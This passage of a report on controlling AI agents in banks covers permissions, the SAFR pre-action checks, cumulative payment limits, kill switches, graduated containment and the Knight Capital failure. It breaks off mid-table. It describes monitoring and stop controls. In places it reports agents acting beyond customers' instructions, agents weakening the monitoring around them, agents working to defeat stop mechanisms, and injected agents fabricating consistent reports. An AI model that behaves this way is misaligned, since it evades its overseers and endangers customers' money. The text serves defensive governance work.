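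In one case from the Agents of Chaos experiment, unsafe behaviour spread from one agent to another. When Kodathala recreated it, one of six models attempted the dangerous action. Deloitte warns that wrongly set permissions can lead to unintended changes that are hard to detect and harder to undo, and that the risks grow more complex when agents deal with outside vendors and other agents.

### Outside agents in customer accounts

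An agent with a customer's password can do most of what the customer can do, and in October 2026 this became a public concern for large US banks. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, cited unnamed sources who said that major banks were finding unauthorised outside agents in customer accounts. The customers had generally given the agents permission and a login, but the access was unauthorised because most banks require customers to log in themselves.

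Mills's sources also described agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the customer's instructions. Many banks can't tell whether a customer ordered an action, so it is hard to know how often agents acted independently.

The five firms below have restricted outside agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes the terms at the first two, and *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026) covers the other three.

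- Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in to customer accounts or carry out transactions on its platforms. Customers can still give certain data-sharing services limited, read-only access.
- Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account.
- JPMorgan Chase won't admit "just any outside agent", according to its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, who considers the risk too great for clients and the bank.
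- Morgan Stanley has blocked outside agents, although it had seen no unauthorised or rogue ones.
- Charles Schwab, a brokerage, blocks unauthorised agents too. Its chief executive, Richard Wurster, receives a daily count of them and said that it was "not many".

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. This is a reason to treat the banks' security warnings with some caution, though it doesn't make them false.

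Banks had a similar dispute over *screen scraping*, in which companies that collect data for financial apps logged in with customers' passwords and copied their account details. According to American Banker's *Wells Fargo, PNC tell Trustly to stop screen scraping customer data*, banks complained that the practice burdened their servers and interfered with fraud detection. An agent that uses a customer's password to move money poses a greater risk than one that only copies a balance.

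Neither Mills nor Dunya News reports that a customer lost money. If one did, it might be unclear who should bear the loss. A person in the industry told Dunya News that a transaction can't be considered unauthorised if the customer shared the login.

Kodathala cites a 2026 survey in which 88% of organisations reported an AI agent security incident in the previous year, but that figure includes suspected incidents, isn't limited to banks, and doesn't show that any incident caused a loss. None of the accounts above describes a bank's own agent losing money or altering records. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a bank that corrects such an error privately has little reason to publicise it.

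## How can a bank limit what an agent may do?

Newer models resist most attacks, but a bank can't rely on a model to refuse every planted instruction or detect every false record. The bank can restrict in advance what an agent's credentials give access to and have separate software check each action before it takes effect. These limits apply whether an attacker is controlling the agent or a clerk has mistyped an account number.

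### Identity and permissions

The payment agent from the last section pays 400 supplier invoices a day at an average of £2,000. It needs its own identity so that the bank can tell its requests from those of other agents and cut it off without stopping the others. It also needs a named employee who answers for it, decides what access it should have and removes that access when the job ends.

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The payment agent needs to read invoices and supplier records and submit payments, but it doesn't need to change a supplier's account number, so its credentials shouldn't allow that. A thief who steals them can then pay only accounts already in the supplier file.

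The table shows invented settings for this agent.

| Limit | Setting | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Reads invoices and supplier records, submits payments, edits nothing | A payment to a false account number already on file |
| Short-lived credentials | The key expires after 15 minutes | Theft within the 15 minutes, or by someone who can renew the key |
| Permitted tools | Four named tools, each at a fixed version | Misuse of a permitted tool |
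| Value cap | No payment above £5,000 without approval | Many smaller payments |
| Rate cap | 60 payments an hour | Slow theft |
| Two-party approval | A person approves larger payments | Anything the person approves without checking |

The limits work better together. If a key expires after 15 minutes and the agent can make no more than 60 payments an hour of up to £5,000 each, a thief who copies a new key can make at most 15 payments, worth up to £75,000 in total. Without the rate cap, software could submit thousands of payments in those 15 minutes. If the key lasted a year, the thief could continue until someone noticed.

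The list of permitted tools should specify versions as well as names. Otherwise the bank would automatically accept a harmful update, such as the postmark-mcp release that stole emails.

Banks commonly require a second person to approve large payments. The same rule should cover small actions that are hard to reverse or that later actions depend on. Changing a supplier's account number moves no money, but every later payment to that supplier will go to the new account. The approver also has to be independent, because another agent built on the same model may repeat the first one's mistake.

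Most of these limits already apply to bank staff. *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026) reports that Menon, a former head of Singapore's central bank, asked why an agent should have looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager. An agent's boundaries should arguably be tighter, because it can place orders much faster than a portfolio manager can.

### SAFR: a check before each action

Permissions determine which kinds of action an agent can take, but not whether the available evidence justifies a particular payment. A *pre-execution check*, which is a control outside the agent, covers this by approving, refusing or escalating a proposed action. The July 2026 white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) describes a detailed design for one.

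The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published it with eight companies. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* names them as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. These firms know how payments and investments work in practice, but they also have an interest in a framework that lets agents operate.

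According to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), the white paper identifies three gaps in banks' existing controls. Banks check models before launch and audit results afterwards, but nobody checks an agent's actions as they happen. When a system refers a case to a person, it often just sends an alert, with no deadline and no record for auditors. Each bank has also built its own safeguards, which don't work with anyone else's.

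Under SAFR, an agent can't act until it has submitted a *governance envelope*. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes this as a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Software then checks the envelope and chooses one of four outcomes:

- **Auto-execute:** the action goes ahead.
- **Observe:** the action goes ahead, but the software flags it for review.
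- **Escalate:** the action waits for a person to decide.
- **Deny:** the action doesn't happen.

The choice depends on whether the bank can reverse the action, how much money is at stake, how badly a customer could suffer, how sensitive the matter is to regulators, and how unusual the action is. "Observe" suits a reminder letter but offers little protection for an instant payment, because the money will be gone before anyone reads the flag.

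#### One payment through the checkpoints

Suppose the payment agent receives a £4,900 invoice from a cleaning company. The bank has set the rules in step 3, since SAFR leaves their content to each institution.

1. **Declaration.** The agent submits an envelope proposing to pay £4,900 to the company's account. It attaches the invoice and the supplier record, and lists the searches it ran.
2. **Identity.** The software compares the agent's credentials with its entry in a register of approved agents. If they don't match, the process stops here.
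3. **Rules.** The software retrieves the relevant rules from a *controls repository*. The supplier must be on the approved list, the account must match the supplier file, and any payment above £5,000 needs approval. A payment to an account number that changed in the past 30 days also needs approval.
4. **Decision.** A *disposition engine* applies the rules. The payment passes the first three, but the account number changed yesterday, so the engine escalates it.
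5. **Review.** An employee phones the company on a number that the bank held before the change. The company hasn't changed banks, so the employee refuses the payment and corrects the supplier file.
6. **Record.** An *audit log* stores the envelope, the agent's mandate, the rules applied, the outcome, the reason for it and the time each stage took. The log only accepts additions, and any tampering leaves a trace.

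If the employee had approved the payment, the payment system should have sent exactly the amount in the envelope to the account number listed there, and refused if either had changed since the approval.

The check depends on the bank's own data. If a fraudster had altered the account number two months earlier, the payment would have passed every rule and gone out automatically. According to Boksic, the white paper warns that a sophisticated injection attack could also make an agent fill the envelope with a fabricated but consistent account of its steps. Boksic therefore recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's requests. The reasoning is sound, although Boksic's employer sells software that makes such records.

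How a bank installs SAFR affects this weakness. According to Fintech News Singapore, a bank can build agents that produce an envelope before each action, or it can place a gateway between existing agents and the systems they use. The gateway intercepts the request itself, so the agent can't misreport the amount. It probably captures less about the agent's reasons, and a bank that can afford both methods would be better protected.

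#### The status of SAFR

SAFR is an industry proposal that no bank has to follow. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), it isn't regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and it doesn't anticipate any. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier MAS frameworks also began as voluntary. MAS is separately finalising guidelines on AI risk that will cover agents.

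There is little public evidence of how well SAFR works. MAS's announcement, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), describes uses in payments, wealth management and client communications, but doesn't report how many wrong actions were stopped or correct ones delayed. The closest test is probably Uchibeke's, which successfully checked recipients against an approved list, but it enforced one precise rule. SAFR also calls for judgements about the quality of an agent's evidence, which are harder to automate.

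### Cumulative limits

Suppose a thief gets a false supplier into the file and waits for the 30 days to pass. The agent then pays that supplier £4,900 twenty times. Every payment is below the £5,000 approval threshold, so no person sees any of them, and the bank loses £98,000.

A *cumulative limit* applies to the total over a period:

```
release a payment of amount a only if
    a ≤ limit for one payment, and
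    total for the last 24 hours + a ≤ limit for the total
```

With a limit of £20,000 per supplier, the first four payments go through and total £19,600. The fifth would bring the total to £24,500, so the software holds it for a person to review. If that person recognises the fraud, the loss is £19,600.

It is hard to decide which payments a limit should add together. The payment agent sends out £800,000 on a normal day, so a limit on its daily total would have to be higher than that, and £98,000 could pass unnoticed.

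| Total for | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | An agent that suddenly pays far more than usual | Theft that replaces genuine payments |
| One supplier, across all agents | Twenty payments to the same account | Theft spread over many accounts |
| All recently added or changed accounts | Theft spread over many new accounts | Accounts that have been false for longer |

The last kind of limit helps against the slow theft described earlier, in which a thief redirected one invoice in 50. If the bank allowed no more than £10,000 a month in unreviewed payments to recently changed accounts, it would hold the sixth £2,000 payment on the first day. The limit would also delay payments to honest suppliers who had changed banks, and staff would have to phone them.

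Small design flaws can make a cumulative limit ineffective. If the total resets at midnight, a thief can send £19,600 just before and another £19,600 just after, so the software should total the payments from the previous 24 hours. If the total includes only completed payments, an agent can submit twenty at once, and each will be checked against a total of zero and approved. The software has to count each payment toward the total as soon as it approves it. And if five agents each have a separate £20,000 limit, they can send four payments each, which again comes to £98,000.

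#### When every agent passes but the result is unfair

Some harms appear only when a bank's decisions are viewed as a whole. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero show in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) how lending agents can each pass a fairness check while the bank approves one group much less often than others. The three work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander but are not writing on its behalf.

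Their example has two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has short credit histories, so the agents' estimates for it are less certain. Each agent lowers an applicant's score to allow for uncertainty:

```
cautious score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty + random error
```

Here λ is how heavily the agent penalises uncertainty. The agent approves anyone whose cautious score reaches a threshold. It passes the fairness check if any two applicants with the same cautious score, in the same circumstances, get the same decision. The threshold rule guarantees this, so every agent passes.

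For example, suppose the estimates for people with long histories and people with short ones both average 650 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50. The threshold is 620 and λ is 1. If uncertainty is 10 points for the first group and 40 for the second, and random error is negligible, the agent approves about 66% of the first group and 42% of the second.

A single agent with the same rule would also produce this gap. The check measures consistency, not approval rates. But a bank with many agents is more likely to miss the gap if it tests each agent separately, and agents that share a signal can all disadvantage the same people. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also point out that valid permissions can combine into an action nobody authorised, such as when one agent edits a supplier record that another uses to make payments.

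Their remedy is to monitor all the agents together and compare the pattern of decisions with the pattern the bank expects. Their proposed indicator equals 1 when the two match and falls towards 0 as they diverge. In a simulation, such a monitor raised the alarm earlier than one that responded only to a prohibited outcome, although they built the scenario to show that this can happen. They present the work as a research agenda and don't claim that it has proved effective in a bank. If a bank derives the expected pattern from past lending that already contained the gap, the indicator won't detect it.

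### Reauthorisation and evidence

When a bank approves an agent, it approves the system it tested. If the supplier then updates the model or someone edits the prompt, the bank is running a different system under the old approval. *Reauthorisation* means deciding again whether the agent should keep its powers.

In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, says that a company should reassess its controls whenever it updates a model, connects a new tool, changes a prompt or broadens an agent's mandate. A new data source should also prompt a reassessment, because it may define "days overdue" differently. Dimitriadis would scale the response to the risk. For the payment agent, the bank might rerun standard test cases after a small prompt change, but require a person to approve every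 payment after switching to a new model until it has tested that model.

In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) makes reauthorisation depend on evidence. The central idea is the *Verifiability Gap*, the difference between the evidence a bank needs to justify a decision and the evidence it has kept. The bank needs fairly little evidence for an agent that only summarises a loan application, but if the agent can refuse the loan, the bank may have to explain the refusal to an examiner six months later.

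Rerunning the agent may not explain an earlier decision. In an experiment with real credit data, a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, which was enough to cross the policy threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal, and the new model's explanation didn't account for it.

Han also tested agents on 32 invented cases in lending, trading, money-laundering checks and portfolio management. Suppliers' updates could make earlier decisions impossible to recreate, even when the bank had changed nothing. Keeping the same model version did not solve this, because the supplier also controls other parts of the system. Changing which agents acted, and in what order, could change the decision even with the same underlying model.

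Consistent results can also be misleading, because an agent that refused every applicant would pass a consistency test. Han found that a system tested on real credit applications could reproduce its decisions perfectly after it had stopped distinguishing between applicants.

The supplier controls the old model, but the bank controls its own records, so the records are the more dependable evidence. For the £4,900 payment, a bank would want to keep:

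- the invoice, supplier record and other data exactly as the agent received them;
- the versions of the model, prompt, tools and rules in use at the time;
- every request to a tool, every reply, and everything one agent passed to another;
- the agent's mandate, the outcome of the check, and the name of anyone who approved the payment.

The third item matters because later agents can't restore what an earlier one left out. If one agent summarises a loan application and omits part of the applicant's income, the next may refuse the loan for a reason that seems sensible given the summary. A reviewer can find the mistake only by comparing the summary with the original application.

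Han treats the strength of an explanation as the share of relevant steps recorded multiplied by how faithfully the records reflect the real cause of the decision. If the records don't reflect that cause at all, the result is zero, however many steps are recorded. This is a reason to prefer logs made by ordinary software over an agent's own account of its reasoning.

Keeping all this takes storage and computing time and reduces flexibility. A bank that can't or won't do it can instead give the agent less authority. Han predicts that evidence will eventually limit how much autonomy banks can defend, even if the agents become capable of more.

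A shared supplier could create the same gap at many banks on the same day. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 and found that two underwriting systems handled between 78% and 90% of automated credit decisions each year, which shows how concentrated such services can become. These systems aren't language-model agents, and the data doesn't show that any bank lost the ability to explain a decision.

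### How much can human approval do?

SAFR sends doubtful cases to a person, who needs enough time to examine them. If each review takes three minutes, reviewing all 400 of the payment agent's daily payments would take 20 hours, which three employees could manage. Reviewing the 200,000 loan accounts in the collections example would take 10,000 hours. Even if the software escalated only 1% of them, the bank would need about 13 people to review a single day's cases. The SAFR white paper calls traditional oversight of each action "operationally impossible" at agents' speed and volume, in a passage quoted by the software vendor Akka.

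Reviewers also tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Someone who has approved 200 correct payments in a row has little reason to expect an error in the next one. Citigroup's frequent pop-up warnings created a similar problem.

Han argues that fluent explanations weaken human review when they don't reflect how the agent reached its decision, and that banks will have to rely more on limiting the agent's actions. Han also expects staff to become worse at checking an agent's work if the agent runs for long periods without them. Both are predictions, since the paper's experiments mainly test whether decisions can be reproduced.

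Better-designed reviews should help. In the cleaning company's case, the employee discovered the fraud by calling a phone number that was on file before the change. The agent's summary would not have revealed the fraud, because it would have repeated the false account number. A bank can also measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to their queue. If they catch 30 out of 50, the bank knows that they miss about 40% of such errors and can set its other limits accordingly.

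The bank also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. Refusing is usually the safer default for a payment, but it could leave a company's staff unpaid if payroll is due that afternoon.

Human approval is most useful for a few large or irreversible actions, when the reviewer has time to consult a source outside the agent. For thousands of small payments, hard caps and cumulative limits are likely to prevent more losses.

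### Know Your Agent

A bank can't choose the model behind a customer's agent, limit its tools or reauthorise it after an update. Several large US banks have responded by blocking or restricting such agents. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which sets authentication standards, told Daly that this is the right decision until agents have credentials that a bank can verify.

FIDO is working with other standards bodies on a system that would let people store and share digital versions of documents such as a driving licence. A customer's agent could then present proof that a verified person had authorised it to take specific actions within set limits, which a password does not carry. If a customer had authorised payments of up to £150 a month to an electricity company, the bank could refuse the agent's request to send £900 to a stranger.

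The foundations are incomplete, however. Digital identity schemes differ between countries, and only some US states offer digital driving licences. Shikiar said that most people "don't know what to do with them".

Singapore plans a protocol for this purpose called Know Your Agent, after the "know your customer" checks that banks already carry out. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced it on 19 November 2026 as part of a new phase of SAFR. According to Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*, it will tell a bank:

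- who the agent is and whom it represents;
- what authority and mandate it has;
- where it comes from and how reliable it is.

A bank could set its own terms for an agent and give it a dedicated, secure channel. Chia advises customers not to give agents their login details until safeguards improve. *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance* (Tan, 2026) also reports that many financial institutions have no channel or terms for agents yet.

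MAS will separately set up a trial in which companies' agents manage cash and customers' agents make payments using digital money. Companies would set their agents' mandates, while the banks would decide the terms for accepting each instruction.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent attaches proof of the customer's authorisation to a transaction, which should make disputes easier to settle, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Electronic Payments International reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa have proposed shared principles for identifying agents, though each would keep its own verification process. Vaughn (2026) criticises the plan in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard* for lacking technical specifications, governance and a timeline.

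Even a verified agent with a genuine mandate can follow an instruction planted in a web page. It may also depend on a model, a data provider and other agents that the customer has never heard of. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the important question is whether every significant step stayed within the customer's mandate, not only whether the account was authorised to pay. A bank that sees only the final request can compare it with the mandate but can't inspect the steps that led to it.

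Chia also asked who should bear the loss when an agent makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions. A signed mandate would probably help with the second case, because the bank could show whether it had released a payment outside the agreed limits. The mandate would not settle who pays when the agent stays within those limits but sends the money to the wrong person.

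## How is a compromised agent stopped, and how does the bank recover?

The limits in the last section reduce what a compromised agent can do, but the agent keeps acting until someone intervenes. The bank has to take away the agent's ability to act, work out what it has already done and repair the damage. *Containment* covers every measure that limits a faulty or compromised agent, from reduced permissions to a full stop. A *kill switch* stops the agent completely and must work independently of it.

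### What a kill switch has to reach

Ending the agent's program is easy but may not stop work the agent has already started. Suppose a thief takes over the payment agent. Before anyone notices, the agent queues payments, passes some invoices to a sub-agent and schedules another run for the evening. If the bank closes only the main program, all of that work continues.

| Part | What happens if the bank misses it | What stops it |
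|---|---|---|
| Running process | The agent keeps sending requests | Ending the program and blocking automatic restarts |
| Credentials | A thief with a copied key keeps paying | Revoking the key and every key issued from it |
| Queued and in-flight actions | Payments already submitted go out | Holding or cancelling them in the payment system |
| Sub-agents | They finish the tasks the agent gave them | Stopping each one, or withdrawing the authority they share |
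| Scheduled jobs | A new run starts in the evening | Suspending the jobs in the scheduling software |
| Vendor-hosted parts | The supplier's servers keep working on the task | A contractual right to a stop, and a tested way to get one |

The legal paper *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats revocation as cancelling every credential derived from the original, including those of sub-agents. Even then, a transaction the agent started can still go through, as Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. In their example, an operator asks for a remote task to be cancelled, gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's key and sees that the program has ended. But a queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and another program picks it up and completes the transaction. This can happen because some systems check a key only when they accept a request.

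In Zhu and Wang's solution, the systems that would carry out the agent's actions refuse them. Suppose every request from the payment agent carries authorisation number 7. The bank first retires number 7 in a central register, so that nobody can issue new keys or tasks under it. Then the payment system, the supplier file and every other system the agent can affect start refusing anything marked 7. Zhu and Wang call this refusal a *fence*. Until a system has its fence in place, late actions can still get through, and the bank has to account for each one.

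A sub-agent may also work for another agent. If the bank's client-vetting agent uses the same document reader as the payment agent, deleting the reader would interrupt legitimate vetting. Zhu and Wang's method lets the reader continue, but only on tasks that the vetting agent's own authority covers.

The method classifies the agent as stopped, not stopped or unknown. If a supplier's system can't provide evidence of a stop, the status stays unknown however long the bank waits. In a small set of scripted tests, an action scheduled before the stop still went through when the operator only cancelled the task, or retired the authorisation without installing a fence. Retiring the authorisation and installing a fence together blocked it. The tests used no real suppliers' systems, so they support the logic of the design more than its practicality in a bank.

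#### Stop buttons that do not stop everything

Developers usually build agents with a *framework*, a software library that runs the agent's steps and offers functions such as "pause" and "cancel". *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and found that none reliably prevented further actions after a stop.

Five of the six frameworks can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, if the agent had started two actions at once and only one needed approval, the other could go ahead during the pause. A person might reject a run after one of its payments had already gone out. Khan also found actions that took effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout.

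These tests used small programs without a language model, which shows that the fault lies in the frameworks. When Khan connected real models, an action went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The models did not trigger the fault in a set of more natural customer-service tasks, because they made changes one at a time. But hostile text could make an agent start two actions together, so a bank can't assume the fault won't occur.

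### Keeping the switch out of the agent's hands

A stop command written into the agent's prompt may fail if an attacker has given the model contrary instructions, and it does not stop someone using a copied key. Developers have also reported agents that weakened the monitoring around them when no attacker was involved. Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that an older machine such as a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a capable agent can work out how its stop mechanism operates and act to defeat it.

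*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to build shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning, with privileges the agent can't change. For a bank, this means the agent's credentials must not let it edit the kill switch, the logs or the rules that trigger a stop. The switch also needs its own login and network route, or a fault that disables the agent's systems may disable the switch too.

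Khan built such a control, a gate that every action must pass before it takes effect. It blocked all the failures found in the six frameworks and added about a thousandth of a second to each change. The result holds only if there is no way around the gate. If the payment agent can also reach the payment system through an old connection that nobody removed, a thief can still use that connection after the bank shuts off the gated route.

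Some proposals give the agent a larger part in its own containment. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that detects an incident and guides the agent to contain it and recover, using the agent's own tools. That may work well for an accidental error, such as a file saved in the wrong place, but it is a poor choice when someone else may be controlling the agent.

### Graduated containment

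Stopping an agent completely is expensive if the alarm is false, so a bank also needs milder measures it can use sooner. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, recommended the sequence "throttle, constrain, human-in-the-loop, then full stop" in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) set out a more detailed version in *MI9*. They worked in model risk management at the British bank Barclays but don't speak for it. The table applies their four levels, and the emergency stop kept in reserve, to the payment agent.

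| Level | What changes | Effect on the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | The agent keeps working, and a person checks high-risk decisions | Large payments wait for approval |
| No new plans | The agent finishes its current task but can't start another | It completes one invoice and then waits |
| Fewer tools | Software removes some tools or makes them read-only | It can read invoices but can't pay them |
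| Isolation | The agent runs in a copy of its surroundings with simulated replies | It "pays" invoices, but no money moves |
| Termination | The agent stops | The bank also has to deal with the queue and the credentials |

The bank could slow the agent down before removing its tools, although this isn't a separate level in MI9. Cutting the agent from 30 payments a minute to one would give staff time to investigate without stopping all supplier payments.

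The bank doesn't have to apply the levels in order. Letting an agent finish its current task makes sense if it has drifted from its usual behaviour, but not if the task is a fraudulent payment. If the bank has strong evidence of an attack, it should remove the payment tool at once. Isolating the agent then helps staff investigate, because they can see what it would have done next. If a parent agent loses a tool, MI9 can also remove that tool from the sub-agents, which could otherwise carry on in the parent's place.

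MI9 sets a level partly from a score for how autonomous and adaptable the agent is and how much it remembers between sessions. The score doesn't include how much money the agent can move, so a simple agent with access to the payment system could score low. The bank would have to add that risk separately.

#### The evidence for MI9

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 scenarios invented by a language model. Another model produced the logs that MI9 and two rival monitoring systems would have recorded, and a model also judged the results. MI9 detected 99.81% of the violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for the rivals.

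MI9 was much less effective at preventing violations than at detecting them. It blocked 57.8% of the attempted violations while they were happening, far more than its rivals' 11.6% and 2.0%, but a bank that read only the detection rate would expect too much. The experiment also never put a working agent through the four levels, so it provides no direct evidence that graduated containment reduces losses or avoids disruption. Wang and colleagues call for validation in live systems and for tests in which someone attacks MI9 itself.

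When events arrive badly out of order, MI9's rule checker may miss a violation. Its designers accept this because they think wrongly halting legitimate work is often the worse error. That is reasonable for reminder letters, but instant payments can't be recalled, so a bank should usually risk halting legitimate payments rather than miss a violation.

### What each minute costs

Suppose a thief controls an agent that makes 30 payments a minute, averaging £2,000 each, and redirects all of them. This agent is busier than the one in the last section and has no rate cap. The bank takes 5 minutes to detect the theft and another 10 to decide to stop the agent. Waiting for the agent's credentials to expire would then take 15 more.

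```
exposure = payments per minute × average payment × minutes until the agent can no longer pay
         = 30 × £2,000 × (5 + 10 + 15)
         = £1.8 million
```

Revoking the agent's credentials as soon as someone decides to stop it removes the last 15 minutes and halves the exposure, to £900,000. An automatic stop after one minute reduces the exposure to £60,000.

These figures count every payment the agent has submitted, including those still being processed. The last column of the table shows what remains if the bank holds each payment for ten minutes before releasing it and cancels everything in the queue the moment the agent loses its access.

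| Method | Payments submitted | Exposure | Still in the queue | Already gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for credentials to expire | 900 | £1.8 million | £600,000 | £1.2 million |
| Revoke after the decision | 450 | £900,000 | £600,000 | £300,000 |
| Automatic stop after one minute | 30 | £60,000 | £60,000 | £0 |

A short hold is therefore very valuable, but only if the kill switch also stops the queued payments. Otherwise they go out after the agent is stopped, and the bank loses the full exposure. Any jobs the thief scheduled for later add to that exposure. If the agent had loaded 200 more payments to go out that evening, worth £400,000, the bank would have to find and cancel those too.

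Stopping the agent itself is rarely the slowest part of the response. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the chipmaker NVIDIA says its monitoring hardware can quarantine a straying agent within milliseconds. In the example, the bank spends half of the 30 minutes noticing the theft and deciding what to do, and faster hardware would not shorten either step.

An automatic stop avoids the wait for a decision but sometimes stops the agent wrongly. If software checks the agent once a minute during an eight-hour day and wrongly stops it once in every 1,000 checks, it will cause about 120 false stops in a year of 250 working days. If each costs £1,000 in delays and staff time, they cost £120,000 a year. Compared with revocation after a decision, the automatic stop saves £840,000 in each real theft of this kind, so it saves more than it costs if such thefts happen more than once every seven years.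 The bank can lower the cost by having the software only pause the agent briefly and hold the queue while a person decides whether to stop it fully.

The automatic stop also triggers only on an obvious pattern, such as 30 payments in a row to unfamiliar accounts. A thief who redirects one payment in 50 takes about £1,200 a minute and may not trigger it for hours.

### When stopping does harm

A bank can't just stop making payments and checking for fraud. If it stops the payment agent on payday, a client's staff may go unpaid. Wang and colleagues give the example of a bank that shuts down a trading agent between two paired trades, which leaves the bank exposed to price movements that the second trade would have offset. Perez compares such cases to a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut the plant down in sequence.

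When an agent that screens payments for fraud stops, the bank can either let payments through unchecked or hold them all. Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments a day, including 100 fraudulent ones that average £500. Letting everything through could cost £50,000 a day, while holding everything would delay 99,900 legitimate payments.

A *fallback* is a simpler way of doing the work until the agent is back in service. For fraud screening, it might be a fixed rule that holds only large payments to new recipients. If the rule held 2,000 payments a day and caught half the fraud, the possible loss would fall to £25,000. Reviewing the held payments at three minutes each would take staff about 100 hours, or a day's work for roughly 13 people.

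*Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026) lists manual processing, fixed rules, a reduced service and alternative systems as possible fallbacks. It points out that if managers won't disable a failing system because essential work would stop with it, the kill switch "exists only on paper". Manual processing is often less realistic than it sounds. If an agent handles 30 payments a minute and a person needs three minutes for each, the bank would need 90 people to replace the agent. The bank would do better to decide in advance which payments are urgent, send those by hand and let the rest wait.

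A safe fallback must also avoid relying on whatever caused the failure, such as a false record or a stolen login.

A bank doesn't always choose when its agent stops. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. A bank whose agent depended on either model would have needed a fallback for more than two weeks, even though its own systems were working normally.

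### Knight Capital, 2012

The best-documented failure to stop a runaway financial system involved ordinary software at Knight Capital, a large US broker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes what happened in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg.

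In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers to prepare for a new trading programme. A technician missed one server, and no second person checked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, and that setting still switched it on in the server that was missed.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

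When trading began, the eighth server received orders with the reused setting and started sending smaller orders. Without the counter, it kept sending them after the original order was complete. Another part of Knight's systems detected that the original orders were complete, but it had no connection to pass this on to the router.

Senior staff soon saw an unusually large position building up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another trading group, but not for the router.

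Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because those servers also started running Power Peg.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute on average. According to the SEC (2013), Knight also paid $12 million to settle the charges.

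The team tried to repair the faulty software by restoring an earlier version, which is a standard response, but here it spread the fault. If staff had disconnected the router first, the same wrong guess would have cost nothing. A bank should therefore cut off a misbehaving agent's access before investigating whether the cause is an attack, a model update or a bad record.

### Stop controls in automated trading

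The closest legal precedents for a kill switch on an agent are the controls that regulators have required on automated trading for years. The US controls are in SEC Rule 15c3-5, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The EU's are in RTS 6, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017). Britain has kept a version in the handbook of its conduct regulator, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (FCA, 2017).

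| | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
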